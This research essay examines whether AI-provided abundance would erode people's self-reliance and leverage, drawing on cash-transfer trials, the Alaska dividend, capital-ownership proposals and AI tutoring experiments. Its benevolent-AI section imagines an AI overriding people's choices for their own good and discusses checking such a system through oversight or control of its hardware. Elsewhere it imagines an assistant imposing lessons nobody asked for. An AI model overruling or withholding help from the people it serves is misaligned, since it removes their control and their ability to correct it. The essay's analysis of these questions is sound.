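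One important similarity is that Gulf governments live mainly on oil revenue rather than their citizens' earnings, much as a future government might live on taxes from AI companies. But most of these states were monarchies before oil made them rich, so the repression may owe more to that history than to the subsidies. Norway also has a great deal of oil and a government that provides generously, yet it remains democratic, probably partly because it was already a democracy when the oil was found. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil money causes autocracy.

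The Gulf also offers some evidence that citizens can keep what they have even when the state doesn't need them. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits, presumably because he feared unrest more than the expense. This would reassure people living under AI-provided abundance only if they could still cause unrest, which would be harder against automated police.

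Spouses who depend on their partner's income face a smaller version of this problem. Chan and colleagues report that women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones, as we would expect if money gives people the power to refuse. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children. For these women, losing earning power and losing bargaining power reinforce each other.

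Some people in this position don't mind it. Among the mothers in one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worst off, even compared with those who worked for the money but would rather have been at home. Dependence seems easier to live with when people choose it, though a woman who was glad to stay at home at 30 can still face the 45% fall at 55.

A dependent wife has more leverage than someone living on AI-provided abundance whose work nobody needs, because she usually does a lot of unpaid work that her husband would have to replace. But she is also subject to one person's moods and temper, and a public payment system with published rules may be much less arbitrary.

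The law can also change a marriage without changing anyone's income. Mostly in the 1970s, American states began letting one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2006) found that domestic violence then fell by about 30% and suicide among women by 8 to 16%. The change may have helped some women who stayed, since a husband who knows his wife can leave has a reason to behave better. Making it easier to leave might similarly help people who depend on an AI provider, but they would need another source of support.

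### Whether people need to be needed

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks work protects people partly because others depend on it. *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025) argues that having a skill others will pay for makes us more secure, whereas someone who pays out a basic income can "just cut off the spigot" if they run short. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who chaired Tulloch's panel, made a similar point there about society as a whole. She said much of ordinary people's power comes from the fact that everything would grind to a halt if they stopped working.

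The argument also appears in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. It has four premises:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Advanced AI could make that work unnecessary.
3. Votes, protests and courts would not fully make up for the lost leverage.
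4. Those who control the AI systems, or the state, would then be able to cut people's support at little cost to themselves.

Therefore people whose work is not needed can't count on being provided for, however generous the payments are at first.

History gives the opening premise some support. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution. Factories needed literate workers who lived close together, which also made it easier for them to organise and strike. Other things changed in the same period, so we can't tell how much employers' need for labour contributed.

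The premise about AI is a forecast, and it holds only if machines replace nearly everyone. Tulloch doubted that people would stop producing things others value, and pointed to Ireland, which pays artists a basic income and has a lively art scene. Piper replied that such work wouldn't preserve people's power if it had no connection to the parts of the economy that produce goods and enforce laws. People can be paid for work that others don't depend on. If every novelist in Dublin went on strike, for example, people there would still be able to eat.

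Most of the disagreement is about whether votes and courts would be enough. Trammell and Ho point out that every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it hardly values, especially the elderly. They also describe how the rich could sustain such an arrangement. If one rich citizen evades tax, the others pay for a legal system that punishes him, and each keeps paying because the rest would punish anyone who stopped. This need not end when machines do the work.

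But pensioners are a less reassuring example than they seem. They vote in large numbers, and without pensions their children would have to support them. Most workers also expect to retire one day, so they have a selfish reason to defend pensions. Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, told the panel that he cared much less about the future leverage of office workers than about the 800 million people who live in extreme poverty now, and that lifting all of them out of it would cost under $300 billion. Rich countries could afford that and haven't done it. They mostly don't need these people's work, these people can't vote in their elections, and their own voters don't expect to end up in the same position.

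The contrast between pensioners and poor foreigners suggests that a vote can protect people who don't work, which counts against the argument. But it protects them only while elections decide who gets what. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would have less influence over this, because the owners of AI could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, described the result to the panel as an income floor that people could only hope nobody would lower.

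The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt that payments would be secure without some other source of power behind them, though it doesn't show that they would end. It also gives a good reason to set up that source while people's work still gives them some power.

### Payments in law or ownership of capital

The simplest safeguard is to write the payment into law, but this protected Alaska's yearly dividend less than residents had assumed. State law sets a formula for the dividend, which goes to every voter and had been popular for decades. In 2016 the governor still vetoed about half of the money, which cut each resident's dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the formula didn't oblige the legislature to pay, because lawmakers must approve the spending each year. The state constitution protects the capital of the fund that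 pays the dividend, but not the dividend itself.

Many political scientists had expected universal benefits to be hard to take away, because so many people would defend them. Bagenstos (2026), in *COVID and the Great Retrenchment*, argues that the pandemic years in the United States undermine this theory. Congress greatly expanded public benefits, recipients were largely satisfied, and the share of people without health insurance fell to a record low of 7.7% in 2023. But Congress then reversed nearly all of the expansion. Opponents succeeded partly by presenting the expansion as charity for the deserving poor, which made it seem no longer needed.

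Bagenstos also argues that employers had a strong incentive to fight universal benefits because such benefits give workers more bargaining power. If so, Santens is right that the payments give people the power to say no, and that power is one reason the payments are hard to keep. Employers who no longer needed workers would lose this motive for opposing the payments, but they would still have to pay the taxes that fund them.

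Owning capital might be more secure than depending on payments. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that would produce most income after artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI and robots able to do nearly all human work. The table follows their order, and its last column draws partly on other examples.

| Arrangement | What people have | How they could lose it |
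|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The goodwill of the owners | The owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income | A payment, and a vote for the politicians who set it | A new law or budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share, through the state, in companies at home and abroad | A government spends or misuses the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with votes in the companies | They sell, or a state confiscates or dilutes the shares |
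| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down some of the machines | Someone disables the devices |

If an AI company moves abroad, a state that owns shares in it can still collect dividends and vote as a shareholder, whereas a state that relies on taxes may lose the revenue. Individual ownership also removes the government as a middleman. But control can't be measured on a single scale, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. A democratic fund that owns 20% of an AI company might influence it more than 50 million small shareholders who never read the ballot papers.

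People could in principle buy their own shares with a basic income, but there are reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash. Many people would save too little, having grown up in a world where they could always earn more. Widespread ownership also protects people who don't own much, because it stops a few owners from dominating politics, but individuals have little incentive to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their neighbours. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of people can separately.

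In 1992, Russia's government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and unsure what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them for very little, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry. Piper worried that the same could happen with shares in future AI profits, since someone who took them for science fiction might sell them to a stranger for $5. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also mean telling adults what they may do with their own property.

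The sums would also have to be much larger than anything governments now offer. Each person would need about $300,000 to receive $12,000 a year at a 4% return. The United States has begun to put $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% annual growth, that would come to about $3,400 by the age of 18, which would yield about $135 a year at the same 4% return. An AI boom could raise returns considerably, but most families would still need a far bigger stake.

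According to Knight, the ownership stake that Altman now prefers could come through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share in AI's productive capacity. Amodei suggested funding income support through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Altman's version would probably leave people less dependent on whoever pays, provided that the shares come with real legal rights. A government can end a benefit by leaving it out of next year's budget, but it would have to confiscate shares, which is more visible and alarms every other owner.

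Property still depends on courts and police, though, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might not need to respect their shares either. Trammell and Ho therefore consider kill switches, which would let people turn off machines as strikers withhold their labour. They offer the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and acknowledge the immense risks of building ways to destroy vital infrastructure. One angry person with a switch for a power station could do a lot of harm. If each switch controlled only a small part of the machinery, thousands of people would have to act together, which would be safer and closer to how strikes work.

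None of these arrangements is fully secure, so it would make sense to combine them. Someone who received a legal payment from one government, owned shares in companies based in several countries and had a vote that counted would be much harder to coerce than someone with only one of these.

### Whether a benevolent AI would remove the problem

If an AI system that controlled the farms and factories supplied everyone generously and could be trusted never to use its position to make people obey, much of the practical harm of dependence would disappear. The rich parent's daughter kept quiet about politics at lunch because she couldn't be sure what would happen if she spoke up. If she knew that nothing would happen to her, she could say what she liked.

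Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who reject Pettit's account, would probably say such people were about as free as anyone else. They think freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a power that nobody will ever use takes away very little of it. On Pettit's account, these people would still have a master, because everything they had would depend on the AI's goodwill.

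The answer depends partly on why the AI is reliable. If people can inspect, correct and replace it, they can enforce its good behaviour, and it resembles the tax office more than the kind master. If it is reliable only because of its good character, they have no recourse when they disagree with it about what is good for them. It might decide, with the best intentions, that nobody should have alcohol or that a town in a flood plain should move, and people who could neither overrule it nor buy elsewhere would have to comply.

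Such an AI could also hide the problem. People with an unreliable provider notice that they depend on it, so they keep savings, learn a trade and join political parties. After fifty years of perfect deliveries, few would bother, and nobody would find out how exposed they were until something changed. That change could come from a company or government able to retrain the AI. People would then really depend on whoever had that access, and they couldn't judge that person's intentions from the AI's kindness.

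A benevolent AI that took people's dependence on it seriously could give some of its power away. It could transfer farms and factories to people outright, help them set up rival suppliers and teach anyone interested how to run the machines. That would be worth doing even if few people took the lessons. But if the AI could still take everything back, people would keep what they owned only as long as the AI chose to let them. To be independent of it, they would need something it couldn't override, such as other AI systems strong enough to check it or control over its hardware, and they would have to secure that before they came to rely on the AI.

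## From small payments to AI-provided abundance

Nobody in a cash trial has had to rely on the payer for everything. The payments covered part of a household's costs for a few years, while employers went on hiring and most of the neighbours went to work. People on both sides of the debate about abundance still cite the results. Those who find them reassuring need an argument roughly like this one:

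1. In rich countries, regular unconditional payments reduced work moderately, did no lasting harm to mental health and left little sign that recipients coped worse afterwards.
2. A very large income would affect people in the same way as a small one.
3. A permanent income would affect them in the same way as a temporary one.
4. Paying everyone would have the same effects as paying a scattered few.
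5. The effects would be the same if few jobs remained.
6. Help from an AI would affect people in the same way as money.

Therefore AI-provided abundance would reduce work moderately and do people little harm.

Someone who wants to protect self-reliance can't reject all this and still cite the four-point fall in American employment as a warning about abundance, because that warning rests on most of the same premises. Corinth and Mayhew emphasise the fall in work, but they also doubt that the pilots' effects would carry over to a world where AI had "already vastly changed the labor market".

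### Ten times the income

In the OpenResearch trial, employment fell by about 0.18% for each 1% of extra income, an elasticity of -0.18. Suppose AI raises a household's income by 900%, from $30,000 to $300,000 a year, without anyone in it having to work.

The simplest extrapolation is a straight line, which multiplies the two numbers:

change in employment = -0.18 × 900% = -162%

The line reaches zero employment when payments are about $167,000 a year. Employment can't fall any further, so the line must be wrong somewhere.

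Economists often assume a constant elasticity instead, which means that each further 1% of income removes 0.18% of the employment still left. Employment then shrinks by a factor of

10^(-0.18) ≈ 0.66

which is a fall of about 34%. That sounds much more reasonable, but nothing in the trial supports it over other curves. Perhaps only one worker in ten would ever quit because of money, and most of those already do so at $1,000 a month. The table shows the fall in employment that each assumption predicts.

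| Assumed curve | 40% more income | Twice the income | Ten times the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7% | 18% | 162% |
| Constant elasticity | 6% | 12% | 34% |
| Only one worker in ten would ever quit | 7% | 10% | 10% |

The trial raised incomes by 40%, and at that increase the three curves almost coincide. The difference between 10% and 34% therefore comes from the choice of curve.

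Even if the constant-elasticity curve is right, we don't know which elasticity to use. The plausible range for the OpenResearch result, a fall of 1 to 7 percentage points, implies a fall of 9% to 50% at ten times the income. Other studies widen the range. Corinth and Mayhew cite a review for the Congressional Budget Office that puts the elasticity between 0 and -0.1, which implies a fall of at most 21%. They also cite a study of the 2021 child tax credit, which gave parents $600 more for a child under six than for an older one. The study found an elasticity of -0.5 among low-income parents of young children, which implies a fall of 68%.

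A few studies offer evidence on whether larger payments reduce work more, but only for payments well short of abundance. Across the American pilots, payments ranged from 18% to 87% of recipients' previous household income, and larger payments didn't reduce employment more. The Swedish lottery study found no strong evidence that the response per dollar changed with the size of the prize, though about 90% of the winners won $1,400 or less.

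All the curves above are also smooth, but people's behaviour might change abruptly as payments rise. A warehouse worker who gets $1,000 a month still can't pay the rent if she quits. At some higher payment she can, and many people might quit at about that amount. A trial that paid less would give no sign of this change.

Extrapolating the gains is no safer. The German payments improved mental health by about 0.3 SD. If the gains grew in proportion to the payments, ten times as much money would improve it by 3 SD, making the average recipient mentally healthier than all but about one person in 700. Nobody expects that, so supporters of giving freely also have to assume that the gains taper off, and they don't know at what payment size.

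### Payments that last

Payments of $1,000 a month add up to $36,000 over three years and $480,000 over 40 years. If recipients spread the money over their whole lives, they would hardly change their plans for the smaller sum but might change them a lot for the larger one, so a short trial would understate the effect of a permanent income. But OpenResearch recipients seem to have spent nearly all the money as it arrived. If people behave like that, a three-year trial may be a better guide to permanent payments than it would be if they spread the money out.

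Designers of the first large income experiments worried about this too. Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States and Canada tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of it as the family earns more. Robert Moffitt's *The negative income tax* (1981) summarises the four American trials, held in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. The early trials were small; the New Jersey one began with 1,216 people in the group that received payments and ended with 983, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

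The Seattle and Denver trial enrolled 4,800 families, more than the others combined. Price and Song, who studied its long-term effects, give the amounts in 2013 dollars. A family of four with no other income got between $17,600 and $25,900 a year and lost 50 to 80 cents of it for each dollar earned. For example, with a guarantee of $22,200 and a loss of 50 cents per dollar, a family that earned $10,000 ended up with $27,200. Adults in these families worked about 12% fewer hours than the control group, but the trial can't show how much of that was an income effect, because the rules also made work pay less.

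The organisers of the Seattle and Denver experiments drew lots to decide whether a family's income guarantee would last three years or five. The original analysis found that husbands and wives reduced their work significantly more under the five-year guarantee, which would suggest that trials understate the effect of permanent payments. However, this finding has not held up well. About 60% of the families were also part of a job-training experiment, and the original researchers made strong assumptions about how the training affected work. When Melvin Stephens dropped those assumptions in *Are there treatment duration differences in the Seattle and Denver income maintenance experiments?*, the difference between three and five years almost disappeared for women. For men, it fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

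Partway through the experiment, the organisers also promised about 150 Denver families that their guarantee would last 20 years. Price and Song report few significant differences between these families and the rest. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and the families may have doubted the promise, which the organisers later broke by ending the payments early.

A temporary negative income tax can also reduce work more than a permanent one would. While the scheme lasts, a worker who takes a day off loses only part of a day's pay, so it makes sense to take time off now and work more later. Unconditional cash doesn't create this temporary incentive, which is one reason to be careful about applying the 1970s results to it.

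The results after the payments ended are more worrying for supporters of giving freely. For the first two years, former recipients worked and earned about as much as the control group. The earnings gap that Price and Song found appeared much later and averaged $1,800 a year. Recipients were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though their children showed no clear effects. Recipients may have saved some of the money and retired earlier, or they may have lost skills during their time off. Either way, a follow-up as short as the German trial's 18 months could miss such an effect.

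The evidence has weaknesses, though. In Seattle, the families who received payments had earned less than the controls before the trial began. The economist W. Craig Riddell and a colleague concluded that random assignment had failed there and in Gary. In Denver and the Canadian trial in Manitoba, they found that single parents already on welfare worked more under a negative income tax. Welfare benefits at the time could fall by nearly as much as a parent earned, so the experiment may have made work pay better for some of them.

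### Alaska's permanent dividend

Alaska's dividend, paid to nearly every resident since 1982, is the best evidence on a payment that is both permanent and universal. Because nearly everyone receives it, researchers can't use other Alaskans as a control group. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska after the dividend began with a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen to best match Alaska's economy and population before the dividend.

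The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people in work, with a main estimate of a 0.1 percentage point rise. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, either because full-time workers cut their hours or because people who would otherwise not have worked took part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled out. Judging by Swedish lottery winners, the extra income alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points. But Alaskans spend much of the money near home, so restaurants and shops need more staff, and studies of similar boosts to local spending suggest a gain of about 1.0 point. Consistent with this explanation, they found that employment held up in businesses that serve local customers and seemed to fall in those that sell outside Alaska, which gain little from local spending. Other researchers compared Alaskans with one another, which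 removes any boost to the whole state, and found that the dividend reduced work.

It is encouraging that forty years of payments haven't led Alaskans to give up work. But the dividend has mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 a person each year, or about $3,900 for an average family, and few people could retire on that. Alaska's experience is therefore evidence against the idea that any permanent payment gradually destroys the will to work, but we can't tell from it what happens when the payment is enough to live on.

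### When everyone gets the money

OpenResearch's larger payments came to $12 million a year, spread over two regions with millions of inhabitants. That is far too little to raise rents in Dallas or lead a supermarket in Chicago to hire another cashier. Even if the payments had changed prices, wages or norms, the trial couldn't have measured the effect properly, because it would have reached the control group too.

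In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment in western Kenya to capture such changes. GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, or about 75% of such a household's annual spending. The researchers sorted 653 villages into 68 groups and randomly assigned each group a high or low share of villages to receive payments. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high-share groups and one-third in the others. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, got the money. At the peak, payments equalled more than 15% of the local economy's annual output.

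A year and a half after the payments began, recipient households were spending about $339 a year more than they otherwise would have, adjusted for Kenyan prices. Households that had received nothing were spending about $335 more. Because both groups gained by similar amounts, simply comparing them would have hidden most of the effect. Households that received no payment gained mainly through higher wages, as recipients spent their money in local businesses. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

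Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Recipients didn't work noticeably less. The researchers suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. A typical shop had one worker and fewer than two customers an hour, so it could serve twice as many people without hiring anyone or raising prices.

These results show that a universal payment can do more good than a trial of individuals would suggest, but only some of the reasons would apply under AI-provided abundance. The Kenyan money came from abroad, so local people weren't taxed to fund it. It also raised wages because people ran the shops and mills. If machines ran them, the extra spending would go to whoever owned the machines. Kenya's spare capacity may be a closer parallel, since AI could make it easy to produce more of most things. But AI couldn't produce more land in the centre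 of London, and a large payment to everyone might mostly raise the prices of things it can't make more of.

The experiment is less informative about norms about work. A one-off payment to a third of a village's households gives people no reason to rethink whether adults should work. GiveDirectly's twelve-year Kenyan trial, which pays every adult in some villages, is a better test, but its recipients still have farms and shops to run.

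### When the old job is gone

Almost every estimate of how money affects work assumes that people can choose whether to work. Someone in Dallas who quit a job in 2022 and regretted it, for example, could look for another while employers were competing for staff. If AI did most jobs, people might lose their work whether or not they received cash transfers, so it would matter less how many of them would have quit. We would need to know how people live on a secure income after losing work they wanted to keep.

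There is very little evidence on the step from small payments to AI-provided abundance. The most relevant American programme is the AI Dividend, which two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, set up for people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) reported in March that the first payments had gone out. The organisers planned to give 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year. The initial funding of $300,000 is enough for exactly 25, and they hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by persuading AI companies to contribute. BIEN noted that the programme isn't a basic income by its definition.

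The programme then launched publicly in May with nearly 50 participants. It offers mentoring and project work as well as cash because the combination lets workers "actually figure out what's next", one organiser said in an interview quoted by Moneywise. This may well help them more than cash alone, but the effects of the money can't be separated from those of the mentoring. The organisers assess applicants and choose recipients on a rolling basis, according to a newsletter article that the forum user porcoesphino reposted. Many of the early recipients were laid-off technology workers or programmers who couldn't find a first job.

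The organisers want to collect data on how the money helps, and interviews could reveal problems that a survey designer wouldn't think of. But without a randomly chosen control group, they can't tell how many recipients would have found work anyway. Even a control group wouldn't help much at this size, because with 50 people in each group and about half of them in work, chance alone could produce a difference of 20 percentage points.

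Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area have attracted attention for a similar reason. Funded by Google, they paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, one of the New York Times reporters who followed some of the recipients, described a community college student with a toddler in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). When her grandfather died, her mother and sister moved in with her, and the payment came to about $325 for each of the four. Tan was most struck by small pleasures that economic data wouldn't record, such as a first birthday party at an amusement park.

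The story illustrates that money given to one person often supports several. It provides no evidence about displacement by AI, because the mother hadn't lost a job to AI.

A larger trial could randomly assign cash payments among several thousand people whose jobs AI had replaced. It would be very useful, but it would test only the early part of the transition, when a copywriter who lost her job in 2026 can still retrain as a nurse. If there were no occupation left to retrain for, her life would be different and she would have less bargaining power.

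### Money or help

People who receive cash still have to decide what to do and then do it themselves. Suppose a man who speaks only English moves to Seville. An extra $1,000 would pay for Spanish lessons, but he would still have to study. An AI could translate every conversation for him, so he might live there for ten years and learn very little Spanish. It could also make him practise until he no longer needed its help. We can't learn from cash trials which would happen, but we have started to learn this from experiments with AI assistants.

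Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest experiments, with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some had only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints and avoided giving away answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, and students with the hints solved 127% more. On a later exam without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints scored about the same. The version with hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice didn't make students better at mathematics.

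Adults at work may respond similarly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code, but they may have been more curious to begin with, since participants chose how to use it.

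Other trials have found gains. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, reports on a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms, where teachers used Google's AI model Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be small.

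The AI did very little of the students' work. About three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% contained direct solutions. Teachers set the goal of each lesson, students worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Students who started one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD or so, compared with about 0.06 SD for those who started one standard deviation below. Giving everyone the same amount of free help could therefore widen differences in skill.

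Some university trials have also found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved learning but did not make students more active in their courses or more satisfied with them. In another university experiment, encouragement to use an AI tool called GPT-UAI raised reported use by 11 percentage points without improving midterm results, but guidance raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations.

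How students use AI help seems to matter more than whether they have it. In a study of more than 6,000 American middle-school students, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly gave some students an AI tutor inside their mathematics software. Those students attempted fewer questions but got more of them right. On a test a week later, the most promising gains came when the software also required three correct answers in a row before students moved on, but even those were only marginally significant. Using AI doesn't always reduce effort. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor helped 334 university students learn for a paid exam without leading them to read less.

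AI can also match human tutors over short periods. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial of 165 pupils in which those taught by an AI did at least as well as those taught by people. Human tutors checked every message the AI wrote, but sent 76% of them with little or no change.

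Two conclusions seem reasonable. The first is that favourable results from cash trials don't show that AI help is safe for people's abilities, because cash doesn't do mental work, such as algebra, for the people who receive it. The second is that an assistant that sometimes holds back an answer can leave people more capable than one that always supplies it, which gives the case for self-reliance some of the experimental support it lacked.

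That support applies only to withholding answers, not to withholding goods. The students in Sierra Leone learned because Gemini asked them questions, and depriving them of food as well wouldn't have helped them learn more. They were also in a classroom to learn, so giving them a hint instead of an answer served a goal they could be expected to share. The man in Seville may not want to speak Spanish. If he only wants to buy a train ticket, an AI that makes him conjugate the verb first would just annoy him.

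### A more direct trial

A trial could come much closer to AI-provided abundance than any has so far. Researchers could choose 24 small towns in a rich country, with about 300 adults in each and far enough apart that few people commute between them. They can't ethically abolish anyone's job, but they could look for towns where a large employer has already announced that AI will replace most of its staff. They would then draw lots to put six towns in each of four groups:

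- Adults in the control towns get a small fee for answering surveys.
- Each adult in the cash towns gets $40,000 a year for 20 years, from a contract in their own name that the funder can't cancel.
- Adults in the "doing" towns get the same money and an AI assistant that carries out whatever they ask.
- Adults in the "teaching" towns get the same money and an assistant that asks people which skills they want to keep or learn. When a task involves one of those skills, it offers to help them do it themselves, but it still does the task if they prefer.

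Comparing the cash towns with the control towns would show the effects of a large, lasting and universal income, including those on rents and wages. Comparing the "doing" and "teaching" towns would show whether the form of help matters when the money is the same. Each year, the researchers would test people's skills without AI and ask whether they were glad of how they had spent their time. They could also offer people a week's work at a randomly drawn wage, as Hussam and colleagues did in the refugee camps, to find out how much they wanted a job for its own sake.

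Researchers could pay scattered individuals $10,000, $40,000 or $100,000 a year and look for an amount at which many of them stop working. They wouldn't need to pay whole towns to learn how the size of a payment affects work.

With six towns in each group, the trial could detect only fairly large effects on prices, wages and norms. The payments in the 18 towns would also cost $216 million a year, and within three years they would exceed the total for all 122 American pilots. Everyone in the towns would know that people elsewhere still went to work, which no experiment smaller than a country could change.

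The question about help would be much cheaper to study. A programme that already pays people who have lost their jobs could offer every recipient an AI assistant, randomly assigning some to an assistant that does tasks for them and others to one that teaches them. A few hundred people and two years might be enough to show whether the groups differed in what they could do once the assistant was switched off.
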